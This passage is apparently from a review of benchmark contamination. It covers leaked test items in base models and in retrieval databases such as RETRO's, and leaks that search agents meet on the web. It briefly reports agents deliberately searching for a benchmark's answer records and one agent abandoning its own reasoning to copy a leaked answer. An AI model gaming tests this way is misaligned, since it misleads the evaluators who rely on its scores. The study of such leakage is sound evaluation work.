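- L2 also requires the answer options, passage or other accompanying material.
- L3 also requires the reference answer.
- L4 would also require the reference reasoning, but only one of the benchmarks had any, so they did not use it.

Text counted as a match even if its capitals or spacing differed, but paraphrases did not. The table shows L3 rates for six of the 20 benchmarks, followed by average scores across all 20.

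| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
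| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The measured leakage can depend heavily on the level chosen. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but has different reference programs, and ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of its questions at L1 but only 6.1% of its items at L3. The method can also produce false positives. WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one can often write the other, and all four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of it. A rate of zero means only that this method found no leakage.

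Marking every leaked item wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last, and it stays last at all three levels. But this adjustment removes more than the inflation, because a model could have answered some of the leaked questions anyway. In the inflation formula, it subtracts pS1 instead of p(S1 − S0). On OpenBookQA, ERNIE answered about 97% of the questions it did not reproduce, against 98.6% overall. On GSM8K the figures are about 87% and 91%. On GPQA-Main it answered about 50% of the questions it did not reproduce and 76% of those it did, while the other three models scored 48% to 51% on the whole test. If the questions ERNIE did not reproduce were not in its training data and were equally hard, these published figures put the inflation at roughly 1 point on OpenBookQA, 5 on GSM8K and 9 on GPQA-Main. It could be larger, because the model may also have trained on questions it did not reproduce.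 Still, the fall from first to last probably exaggerates the effect of leakage on ERNIE's scores.

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) reports 33.5 trillion tokens of training data and presents the model as "a clean research baseline". Baidu means a single checkpoint with no later training, from which researchers can measure what their own methods add. The leak makes those measurements less reliable, because a method that only made the model better at recalling test answers would look like an improvement. The size of the training data also suggests that the test items appeared many times, or late in training, since models in the *Hubble* experiments poorly remembered passages that were rare in a large corpus.

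Qin and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, after its later training. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model's output included grading rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor.

### Why the effect is large in some tasks and slight in others

In speech recognition, the audio mostly determines the words. One of the text-only models had a perplexity of about 124 on LibriSpeech sentences, but the punctuated recognisers, which had the audio, had a perplexity below 2, roughly equivalent to choosing between one or two words at a time. Having the book in the training data therefore helps only where the sound is ambiguous, as with an unusual name.

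Tseng and colleagues suggest that contamination changed the probabilities too little to reorder the candidate transcripts. The recogniser uses beam search, which keeps the most probable partial transcripts (four in this case) and outputs the best one at the end. On the leaked part of test-clean, contamination lowered perplexity from 1.611 to 1.604, which makes a twenty-word transcript about 9% more probable. If the other candidates' probabilities stayed the same, the leak would have moved a correct transcript into first place only if its probability was already within about 9% of the leading candidate's.

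Translation allows far more correct answers, but BLEU rewards only those close to the reference. A model can therefore gain a lot from remembering the reference, but it needs a cue to recall the right text. Paired training provides that cue by teaching the model to produce the English reference from the German sentence. A model trained on the English alone hasn't learned that link, and probably reproduces the memorised wording only if its own translation happens to begin the same way.

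The number of copies also matters. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A single copy made the reference solutions markedly more probable, but with up to 10 copies the models still solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, which confirms that the models were reciting. A model writes out a whole solution only if each token is the most probable one at that point, so probabilities can rise a long way without changing the score. In multiple-choice tests, the correct option only has to become more probable than a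 few others, so a small rise can be enough.

Long answers are harder to recite, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by adding randomness to the choice of each token. For the largest model, trained on 316 copies, this cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. A system that can look up the text during the test does not have this problem.

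## When the source text is in a fixed retrieval database

A retrieval-augmented language model searches a collection of texts and uses the passages it finds to help predict the next words. If the collection holds a near-copy of the test text, the model can copy from it without having memorised anything. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, studied this problem in RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), which searched a database of 1.75 trillion tokens. RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile with a twenty-fifth of the parameters, so it was important to know how much of that performance came from leakage.

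### How the lookup works

The researchers cut the database into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, an existing language model called BERT produced a list of numbers representing its content. The database stored this list with the chunk itself and the 64 tokens that came next in the original document. RETRO then processes a text in a repeating cycle:

1. BERT turns the latest 64-token chunk of the text into a list of numbers.
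2. A search finds the stored chunks with the closest numbers, which are called neighbours.
3. A small network encodes each neighbour together with the 64 tokens that followed it.
4. The main model uses these encodings, along with the text so far, to predict the next 64 tokens.

If the database contains a copy of the test text, the closest neighbour is the chunk RETRO has just read, and it is stored with the continuation RETRO has to predict. Given the opening lines of *Hamlet*, RETRO found copies of the play and continued the scene correctly. With retrieval switched off, the same model invented dialogue and eventually repeated "Approach me not".

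A model without lookup has to rely on what it remembers from training, and a single copy of a text usually changes that very little. RETRO's database also included all of the available web text, while RETRO and the ordinary model used as a baseline both trained on about 419 billion tokens, which covered at most a quarter of that web text.

### Copies that passed the filter

Borgeaud and colleagues tried to keep test text out by removing any training document that was too similar to a test document, meaning that at least 80% of the distinct 13-token sequences found in either document appeared in both. They also took the test articles of Wikitext103, a language-modelling benchmark made from Wikipedia, out of their copy of Wikipedia. Then they tested one RETRO model on Wikitext103 with several databases, including MassiveText, their own mixture of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and code.

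| Database | Tokens | Perplexity, validation set | Perplexity, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 0 | 21.53 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.46 | 18.97 |
| C4 (web pages) | 174 billion | 12.87 | 10.23 |
| 1% of MassiveText | 18 billion | 18.92 | 20.33 |
| 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 13.54 | 14.95 |
| All of MassiveText | 1,792 billion | 3.21 | 3.92 |

RETRO's weights were the same in every row, so the fall from 18.97 to 3.92 came entirely from the change of database. The researchers attribute the very low figures partly to copies that their filter missed. Removing the articles from Wikipedia would not have removed copies on other websites, such as those that Alshomary and colleagues found, and a web page that reproduces an article among a lot of other text would pass the 80% test. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models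 with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, later found that this kind of filter let near-identical documents through, so they also removed any document sharing a run of 32 words with the test text.

### RETRO's overlap measure and how to read its curves

To see how far the gains depended on such copies, Borgeaud and colleagues measured the overlap of each test chunk with the training data. They looked up the chunk's ten closest neighbours and found the longest run of consecutive tokens that it shared with any of them:

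r(C) = s / m

Here m is the number of tokens in the chunk C, at most 64, and s is the length of the longest shared run. A 64-token chunk that shares a run of 16 tokens has an overlap of 25%. The measure misses paraphrases, which some other overlap measures can catch.

The researchers then computed the model's loss on only those chunks whose overlap was no higher than a limit α:

bpb(α) = (total loss, in bits, on chunks with r(C) ≤ α) / (total bytes in those chunks)

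This measure is called filtered bits per byte, and a lower score is better. At α = 100% it covers the whole test set, and lowering α removes the chunks with the longest copied runs. At 12.5%, the lowest limit tested, a full-length chunk shares at most 8 consecutive tokens with its neighbours.

On Wikitext103 and C4, the loss of both RETRO and the baseline fell as α rose, but RETRO's fell more steeply. On Curation Corpus, a set of articles with summaries, RETRO was better by a small, roughly constant amount at every α. This was expected, since the researchers scored only the summaries, which were not in the database. RETRO still beat the baseline on all three datasets at α = 12.5%.

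The slope of such a curve indicates how much a model exploits leakage, but comparing the two models' curves is more informative than looking at one alone. Text that appears in many places is often stock wording that is easy to predict anyway, and the baseline may have trained on some of the copies. Suppose the baseline scores 0.80 on all chunks and RETRO scores 0.60 (lower is better), while on chunks with at most 12.5% overlap they score 0.85 and 0.78. RETRO's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07. The 0.07 gain doesn't depend on long copied passages, and the other 0.13 is a rough estimate of inflation.

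That estimate could be too high, because chunks with long overlaps probably also have more relevant material in the database, so retrieval would help more with them even without copying. It could also be too low, because the chunks that pass the filter still contain short runs of copied text.

Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that leakage caused only a modest part of RETRO's gains. Their best evidence is a test on 23 Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised after the researchers collected their data. RETRO beat the baseline on these articles at every model size. But the Wikitext103 result for the full database is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

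### How much of the gain comes from shared words

A chunk that passes the 12.5% filter can still contain several short runs from its neighbours. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, tested whether the remaining gain came from those runs. They rebuilt one of the smaller RETRO models with a public database of 52 billion tokens and looked at each token separately.

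For each token, they counted the tokens in the longest run that ended there and also appeared in a neighbour retrieved for it. Suppose the test text is "the bridge closed in March" and the neighbour contains "the bridge closed again in spring". The count for "closed" is 3. For "in" it is 1, because "closed in" does not appear in the neighbour, and for "March" it is 0.

Switching the lookup on reduced the loss by 11% overall, with reductions ranging from 3% on Wikipedia to 42% on GitHub code. Almost all of the reduction came from tokens with a count of at least 1. On tokens with a count of 0, the lookup made predictions slightly worse on balance. Norlund and colleagues conclude that RETRO gains almost exclusively by copying, so a gain at 12.5% overlap is not good evidence of anything more sophisticated.

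The criticism of the 12.5% threshold is convincing, but the result does not mean that the whole gain is leakage. The researchers sorted tokens by whether the correct token appeared in the neighbours, which is close to sorting them by whether the lookup was useful. For example, a model predicting an article about a tennis final might take the loser's name from a news report of the match. The name counts as a shared token, although the report is not a copy of the article. But some of the overlap was plain duplication. The number of tokens jumped at a count of 65, which happens when a neighbour and its continuation both match the test text.

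The experiment used only about 2.5% as much data as the original. Its baseline was the same model with the lookup switched off rather than a model trained without it, but this limitation is probably minor because Borgeaud and colleagues had found the two kinds of baseline nearly equal.

In a follow-up by the same group, *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) found that the gain on a chunk correlated better with the share of tokens it had in common with its neighbours (0.49) than with their similarity in meaning (0.33). They then replaced the search by meaning with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by shared words and gives rare words more weight. This lowered perplexity from 10.87 to 8.95 without any retraining of the model; perplexity with no lookup was 14.00. Finding neighbours that share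 more words therefore does cause a larger gain.

Some of the gain from retrieval remains after strict filtering. Shao and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a database of 1.4 trillion tokens and filtered it at several levels of strictness. On language modelling, stricter filtering removed much of the benefit, but retrieval still helped after they dropped every document sharing a run of 8 words with the reference. On Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries with answers from Wikipedia, filtering made little difference. The full database raised the score from 26.6 to 34.6, and Wikipedia alone raised it by the same amount. That gain is legitimate because the task is to find answers in Wikipedia.

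### A long-answer benchmark where the lookup had no effect

A high score from a system that retrieves text doesn't prove that retrieval contributed to the score. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system for ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The system retrieved seven Wikipedia paragraphs for each question, wrote an answer from them, and took first place on the public leaderboard.

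The researchers then replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia. The score fell only from 24.42 to 24.20 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference. Human judges had no clear preference either. When the system was set to write less randomly, 40% preferred the answers based on retrieved paragraphs and 33% preferred those based on random ones. When it was set to write more randomly, 31% preferred the answers based on retrieved paragraphs and 37% preferred those based on random ones.

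One likely reason is that the system had trained on similar questions. Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions, found the seven most similar training questions for each, and asked crowd workers to compare them. For 81% of the validation questions, at least one training question had approximately the same meaning. The dataset's makers had tried to remove such duplicates by comparing words, but that method misses questions that are reworded.

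Another reason is that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of long answers. The table shows scores on the validation set.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier retrieval system | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier retrieval system | 18.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest answer to any of the seven most similar training questions | 21.1 |
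| Longest human reference, scored against the other references | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Best-scoring answer to any of the seven most similar training questions | 28.5 |

Copying an answer from the training set beat two retrieval systems. The best-scoring copied answers beat every system, although picking them requires knowing the references. But repeating the question also scored well. The new system outscored the longest human answers, even though judges preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%.

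The overlap seems to have added very little to the system's score. When an automatic classifier divided the questions, the system scored 24.6 on those with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.2 on the others. With the crowd workers' labels, the scores were 24.3 and 24.8, though only 53 questions had no paraphrase. These small differences don't prove that the system learned nothing from the duplicates, because a metric that barely separates good answers from bad ones would also hide most of the benefit of leakage.

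### Document ranking, where leakage did little

The ranking models that choose which documents to return can also train on test questions. In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) examined models trained on queries from MS MARCO and ORCAS, two large collections of web searches. The models were tested on Robust04, a benchmark of 250 search topics over older news and government documents. This is called zero-shot testing because the models are not trained on the test collection. Using an automatic search and a manual check, the researchers found near-duplicates of 69% of the Robust04 topics in the training queries.

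They trained five kinds of model on data without these queries, with them, and with Robust04's own topics and relevance labels as an upper bound. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

| Model | No leakage | Near-duplicate queries | Robust04's own topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duet | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.224 |
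| KNRM | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.309 |
| monoBERT | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.396 |
| monoT5 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| PACRR | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.391 |

The near-duplicates helped only KNRM and slightly hurt the other four models. They helped more on two smaller benchmarks with newer documents. On one of these, all five models improved, with monoT5 rising from 0.417 to 0.448, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Even small gains could change a ranking. On Robust04, KNRM with leakage overtook Duet without it.

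The models memorized some of what they had seen and usually gave leaked relevant documents higher scores than models without leakage did. But much as in the speech experiments by Tseng and colleagues, memorization changed the scores too little to reorder the candidates much. For monoT5 on Robust04, the average position of the leaked relevant documents was 20.13 with leakage and 20.15 without.

The type of leak also limited the damage. The near-duplicate queries came with relevant web pages, while the correct answers in Robust04 are documents from a different collection, so memorizing the web page for "lyme disease" doesn't identify the right newspaper article. RETRO's leak was more direct because the database contained the exact words the model had to predict.

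### Test questions written from the indexed documents

Many organisations now build assistants that answer questions from their own documents, and test them on questions that a language model has written from those same documents. In a practitioner's post, *The Corpus-Provenance Gap in RAG Evaluation*, Shin (2026) describes this practice as widespread. The teams Shin had worked with or advised often drew every test question from documents in the index, so the system was never tested on a question that its documents couldn't answer.

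This is acceptable if developers claim only that the system can find what is in its documents, but they often use the score to predict how well the system will serve its users. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested that prediction on a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions from the chatbot's documents and collected 322 from students. For 49% of the students' questions, they could not identify a single document in the index that held the answer.

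For the remaining 165 student questions, the chatbot's search put the right document in its top five results 53% to 55% of the time, depending on the configuration, compared with 82% to 90% for the generated questions. Across all 322 student questions, the best configuration found a correct source for about 28%. Using the generated questions to choose a configuration would also have led to the wrong choice, because a hybrid search that includes exact word matching scored highest on them but had no advantage on the students' questions and took eight times as long as the fastest option.

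The gap of roughly 30 to 37 points does not measure inflation from having the source in the index, because the source was there for both sets of questions. The students' questions were shorter, averaging 6.8 words against 15.7 for the generated ones, perhaps because a survey encouraged brevity. They also concentrated on a few pages, so always returning the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on them, as high as the best search. The generated questions may also have been easier because they reused the documents' wording, but Kucia and Gawlik did not measure that.

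Developers can reduce this reuse by instructing the query generator to avoid names and rare words from the source document. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes this approach for synthetic queries used to train a search model. Names still leaked through at rates of 1.7% to 6.4%, depending on the task. Avoiding these words makes the document harder to find by matching words, but every question still has its source in the index.

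Shin suggests removing about a fifth of the documents, writing some questions from those, and treating any drop in the score as a measure of inflation. But if the system is meant to look things up, a drop doesn't necessarily indicate inflation. The removed documents are more useful for testing whether the system declines to answer when it lacks the information.

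## When an agent finds the source by searching the web

Testers can check a fixed retrieval database for the source text before they run a benchmark, but they can't do this for an agent that searches the live web, because nobody knows in advance which pages it will open. The agent reasons about the question, takes an action such as a search, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it gives a final answer. A search returns a ranked list of links with short snippets, and the agent has to open a link to read the whole page.

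Suppose that an agent has to answer PubMedQA's question about statins and atrial fibrillation without the abstract, and searches for the question's wording. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three ways in which it could meet the benchmark. (They are a different group from the one behind *Wiki Live Challenge*.)

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that points to the benchmark, such as a PubMedQA page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The agent has not opened the page yet.
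- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page that contains the question's exact wording, or the passage it came from, but not the reference answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent opens a page that contains the question together with its answer.

One example comes from MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, opened a page on the homework site Chegg that gave the answer. It then dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

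Agents sometimes search for the benchmark deliberately. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are short but hard to find on the web. In one, an agent reasoned that its question probably came from a benchmark, searched for the exact text, and found a dataset record with the answer. It had already found the same answer in independent sources, so the leak may not have affected the result. Other agents found answers in logs of earlier tests, in research papers that used the questions as examples, and in a GitHub discussion that corrected the spelling of a reference answer.

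### Copies of benchmarks on Hugging Face

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often this happened with three agents from the search company Perplexity (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025). They used three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 expert-level questions from over a hundred fields; SimpleQA, with 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, with 448 graduate-level science questions, each asked four times. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved any Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name.

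| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

The researchers summarise these rates as about 3%, which fits HLE but is too high for SimpleQA. Most of the pages were copies of the benchmarks, including the answers, that other users had uploaded. This is answer leakage, which can happen to any published benchmark, even if its makers wrote every question themselves.

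On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly and scored about 7 points lower on the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant because only about 50 questions were contaminated. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions and sometimes did slightly worse.

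The contaminated questions could have been easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by roughly 15 points. Blocking the site also lowered Sonar Deep Research's score on GPQA, although the comparison with clean questions had shown no benefit from the leak.

By the inflation formula, a 15-point gain on 3.4% of the questions adds about half a point to an HLE score. Han and colleagues argue that even small leaks matter on HLE, noting that OpenAI's o3 model led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points. Half a point would not have closed that gap, but it could reverse the ranking of two models with closer scores. The true inflation may be larger, because the check could not detect copies on other sites. Inflation also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging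 Face link in these mid-2025 tests, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### What else the agents found

To see how much other pages contributed, Han and colleagues also ran the benchmarks with no search at all, with search limited to Hugging Face, and with search limited to pages dated before the benchmark's release.

Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE and more than doubled it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains. GPQA scores hardly changed under any restriction, so the agents apparently didn't need search for most of the GPQA questions they got right.

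The Hugging Face-only condition was meant to show the most that site could contribute. Agents scored well below what they reached with older pages from the whole web. This suggests that they often failed to find or read the copies there, even when they could search nothing else.

The date restriction lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. Pages from after the release therefore helped, and some may have been copies or discussions of the questions. But the drop is not a measure of leakage, because newer pages can also contain ordinary information useful for answering a question, and the filter relied on page dates that were sometimes missing.

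### Six medical benchmarks

Wang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face and separated pages that gave the answer from pages that didn't. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, whose searches and reasoning can be inspected, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. Medical exam questions are useful for studying leakage because revision sites, forums and flashcard collections copy them widely.

The table shows the agent's accuracy, grouped by the most revealing material it found, with the number of questions in brackets. The last column combines two groups from the study, those where the agent also opened a page with the question but no answer and those where it didn't.

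| Benchmark | No leakage | Metadata only | Context, no answer | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 92.8% (872) | 88.0% (351) | 68.8% (16) | 97.1% (34) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.2% (382) | 94.7% (114) | 100% (6) | 97.6% (42) |
| MedMCQA | 90.2% (533) | 84.4% (934) | 61.7% (115) | 94.9% (507) |
| MedXpertQA | 37.6% (1,456) | 44.3% (971) | none | 73.9% (23) |
| HLE-149 (biology and chemistry) | 20.8% (77) | 27.3% (66) | 0% (3) | 100% (3) |
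| Medbullets5op | 74.4% (203) | 80.3% (81) | 60.0% (5) | 88.9% (9) |

In all six benchmarks, the agent was more accurate on questions where it found the answer than on questions with no leakage. Where it found only metadata, its accuracy was higher than with no leakage in four benchmarks and lower in two. In five benchmarks, it sometimes found the question's context but not the answer. Its accuracy on those questions was lower than with no leakage in four of these benchmarks, though only MedMCQA had more than 16 such questions.

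The metadata column is hard to interpret because its rule was very broad. The rule flagged any web address containing the word "test" or "question", so an ordinary page about a blood test could be flagged. It flagged three-quarters of the MedMCQA questions, and many of those flags probably had nothing to do with the benchmark.

The context column is also less damning than it looks, because it contains only searches that found a question's text but never its answer. If the agent later found the answer too, the question moved to the last column. Finding the text often did lead to the answer. On four of the benchmarks, an agent that had found the text was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at any later step as one that had not.

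If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, the answers the agent found raised its score by 2.4 points on MedMCQA, 1.5 on HLE-149, and less than half a point on each of the others. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, which appears to be the difference between the agent's 24.8% on all of HLE-149 and its 20.8% on the questions with no leakage. That estimate is too high, because the agent found only three answers on HLE-149, and getting all three questions wrong would have lowered its score by two points.

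Leaked answers also explain little of the benefit of search on the harder benchmarks. On MedXpertQA, search raised accuracy from 28.5% to 40.6%. The agent answered 17 questions correctly after finding their answers, which accounts for at most 0.7 points of the 12-point gain. MedMCQA is different because the agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the questions. Search raised accuracy there from 72.5% to 87.3%. If the agent would have scored only 72.5% on the leaked questions without the leak, the inflation would be about 5 points, or a third of the gain.

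### Before and after the answer appeared

Wang and colleagues also followed the agent's predictions step by step. The table shows how often the agent's current prediction was correct when a leak occurred and one step later.

| Benchmark | Metadata | Context, no answer | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 48% → 31% | 5% → 23% | 8% → 90% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 53% → 37% | 19% → 48% | 18% → 82% |
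| MedMCQA | 28% → 17% | 14% → 26% | 19% → 79% |
| MedXpertQA | 7% → 6% | 0% → 0% | 8% → 48% |
| HLE-149 | 10% → 8% | 0% → 0% | 20% → 100% |
| Medbullets5op | 25% → 16% | 0% → 11% | 0% → 80% |

Most of the large jump after the agent found an answer is probably not a gain in accuracy, because the researchers counted a step with no prediction as wrong. On MedQA, the same agent answers 89% of questions correctly with search switched off, so the 8% must mostly reflect steps at which it had not yet given an answer. The leak made it stop searching and give one. Similarly, the fall after metadata leakage probably means that the agent kept searching, not that the benchmark's name misled it.

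In some benchmarks, accuracy one step later is also lower than final accuracy. Websites sometimes list the answer options in a different order, so the agent could copy the wrong option at first and correct itself a step or two later.

The researchers then applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here they measured the number of steps until the agent's first correct prediction, instead of the time until a death. At each step, the method takes the questions the agent has not yet answered correctly and compares those where a leak has already occurred with those where it hasn't. The hazard ratio estimates how much more likely the agent is to answer correctly at that step if a leak has occurred. A ratio of 2 means roughly twice as likely, and a ratio below 1 means less likely.

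The ratio for found answers ranged from 2.2 to 8.9. It was significantly above 1 on every benchmark except Medbullets5op, where it narrowly missed significance. The 8.9, from HLE-149, is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 32. The ratio for metadata was below 1 on five benchmarks, significantly so on four. The ratio for context was significantly below 1 on MedQA and MedMCQA and unclear on the others.

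These ratios measure how soon the agent reached a correct answer, not how many questions it eventually got right. A leak would raise the ratio even if the agent would have worked out the same answer five steps later. The low ratios for metadata don't show that seeing a benchmark's name does harm, because an agent that is struggling with a question searches more, and every extra search is another chance to find a page that the rule flags.

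### Are leaked questions equally hard?

Wang and colleagues assume that leaked and clean questions are about equally difficult. Results from Pang and colleagues make it possible to check this for BrowseComp. They measured the accuracy of five open agents on the same leaked questions with and without a filter that blocked the leaks. The agents' overall scores and leakage rates also imply each agent's accuracy on the other questions.

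| Agent | Share of questions leaked | Leaked questions, with access | Leaked questions, access blocked | Other questions (calculated) | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.2% | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 63.6% | 0.1 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 59.8% | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 2.7 |
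| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 69.4% | 0.6 |

The assumption doesn't hold, because the last two accuracy columns don't match. The leaked questions were harder than the others for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Agents-A1 and XYZ-Aquila-mini, and easier for Apodex-mini and BigBang-V1. Comparing leaked questions with the others would therefore misstate the gain from access. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the comparison would give a gain of 7 points on leaked questions, but blocking access lowered accuracy on them by 26 points. For Apodex-mini, it would give a gain of 17 points, but blocking access lowered accuracy by 5.

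Some of these differences may be chance, since the percentages imply only about 27 leaked questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 42 for Apodex-mini. The clearest case is Agents-A1, which had about 140 leaked questions and, with access blocked, scored 13 points lower on them than on the rest. This fits the idea that agents come across leaks when they are stuck and search for longer, which would also explain why Han and colleagues saw an effect on GPQA only after they blocked Hugging Face. But a leak can also turn up early in a search, and an agent may find copies of well-known, easy questions more often, so there is no reason to expect the error always to go in the same direction.

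The 2.4-point estimate for MedMCQA could therefore be too high or too low. Rerunning the leaked questions with the answers blocked would give a better estimate.

### A high leakage rate with little to gain

Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. The researchers could see only the addresses of the pages each agent visited, so they compared those pages with the questions and checked the matches by hand. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, had visited a page with the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 questions. Step Deep Research, from the Chinese company StepFun, had for 9, and Valyu Deep Research for none.

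Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it. Even if the leaks caused the whole difference, they added only two correct answers, which could easily be chance. Most of the 60 leaks must have involved questions that Gemini could already answer, so p was large but S1 − S0 was close to zero.

An exact measure of the inflation would compare Gemini's score with its score when a search finds no leaked answers, which nobody measured. Gemini could score lower with such a search than with no search. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that looking up medical texts lowered GPT-4's MedQA score from 84.0% to 82.8%. Leaked answers could therefore have inflated Gemini's score by a little more than two points. The 97% may also include some training contamination, which blocking web pages wouldn't remove, since MedQA has been public since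 2020.

### Valyu and PubMedQA

A specialised search service can still cause leakage when it covers the source of a benchmark's references. Wang and colleagues suspected that Valyu had avoided copies of MedQA's exam questions because it searches selected sources such as PubMed. They tested this idea on 100 questions from PubMedQA, whose reference source is PubMed itself. The main text of their paper gives a leakage rate of 78%, but an appendix gives 65 questions out of 100, and the paper does not explain the difference.

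The explanation is plausible, since Valyu advertises full-text search over more than 37 million PubMed papers. But its *data coverage* page also lists ordinary web search, so access to specialist sources doesn't by itself explain the zero on MedQA. Either way, the contrast shows that an agent's leakage rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another, because leakage depends on whether the references came from something the agent can search.

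PubMedQA also shows a limit of the finding that context alone doesn't help. Wang and colleagues count the original article a question came from as question-context leakage. A typical exam question describes an invented patient, and a page that repeats the description doesn't necessarily reveal the diagnosis. In PubMedQA, however, the original article also contains the answer, and the same will be true of many benchmarks built from published text.

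Researchers disagree about whether this is leakage. Xiong and colleagues treat finding the article as the task. They removed the abstracts from PubMedQA and had language models answer the questions using a search over medical texts. When the search covered PubMed, it ranked the right abstract first for 79.6% of the questions. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy with different collections. The ranges cover several search methods.

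| Texts available | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 65.0% |
| PubMed | 54.8–69.0% | 63.7–66.7% |
| StatPearls (clinical reference articles) | 23.2–30.6% | 64.7–67.5% |
| Wikipedia | 22.2–31.0% | 63.5–66.0% |

Only PubMed helped with PubMedQA, and it made almost no difference to MedQA. The gain on PubMedQA must come largely from the source articles, because other medical texts lowered the score. The size of the gain is misleading, though, because it starts from 36%, and answering "yes" to every question would score 55%.

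There is a good case for their approach, because a doctor with a research question would search PubMed, and an assistant that finds the relevant study and reports its conclusion correctly is useful. But the study is unusually easy to find in PubMedQA, since the question is usually the article's exact title, and a doctor would rarely phrase a question that way.

The argument for calling it leakage is that Jin and colleagues meant to test reasoning, and reading the conclusion makes the questions easier. A person who read the abstract without its conclusion answered 78.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.4% for a person who could read the conclusion.

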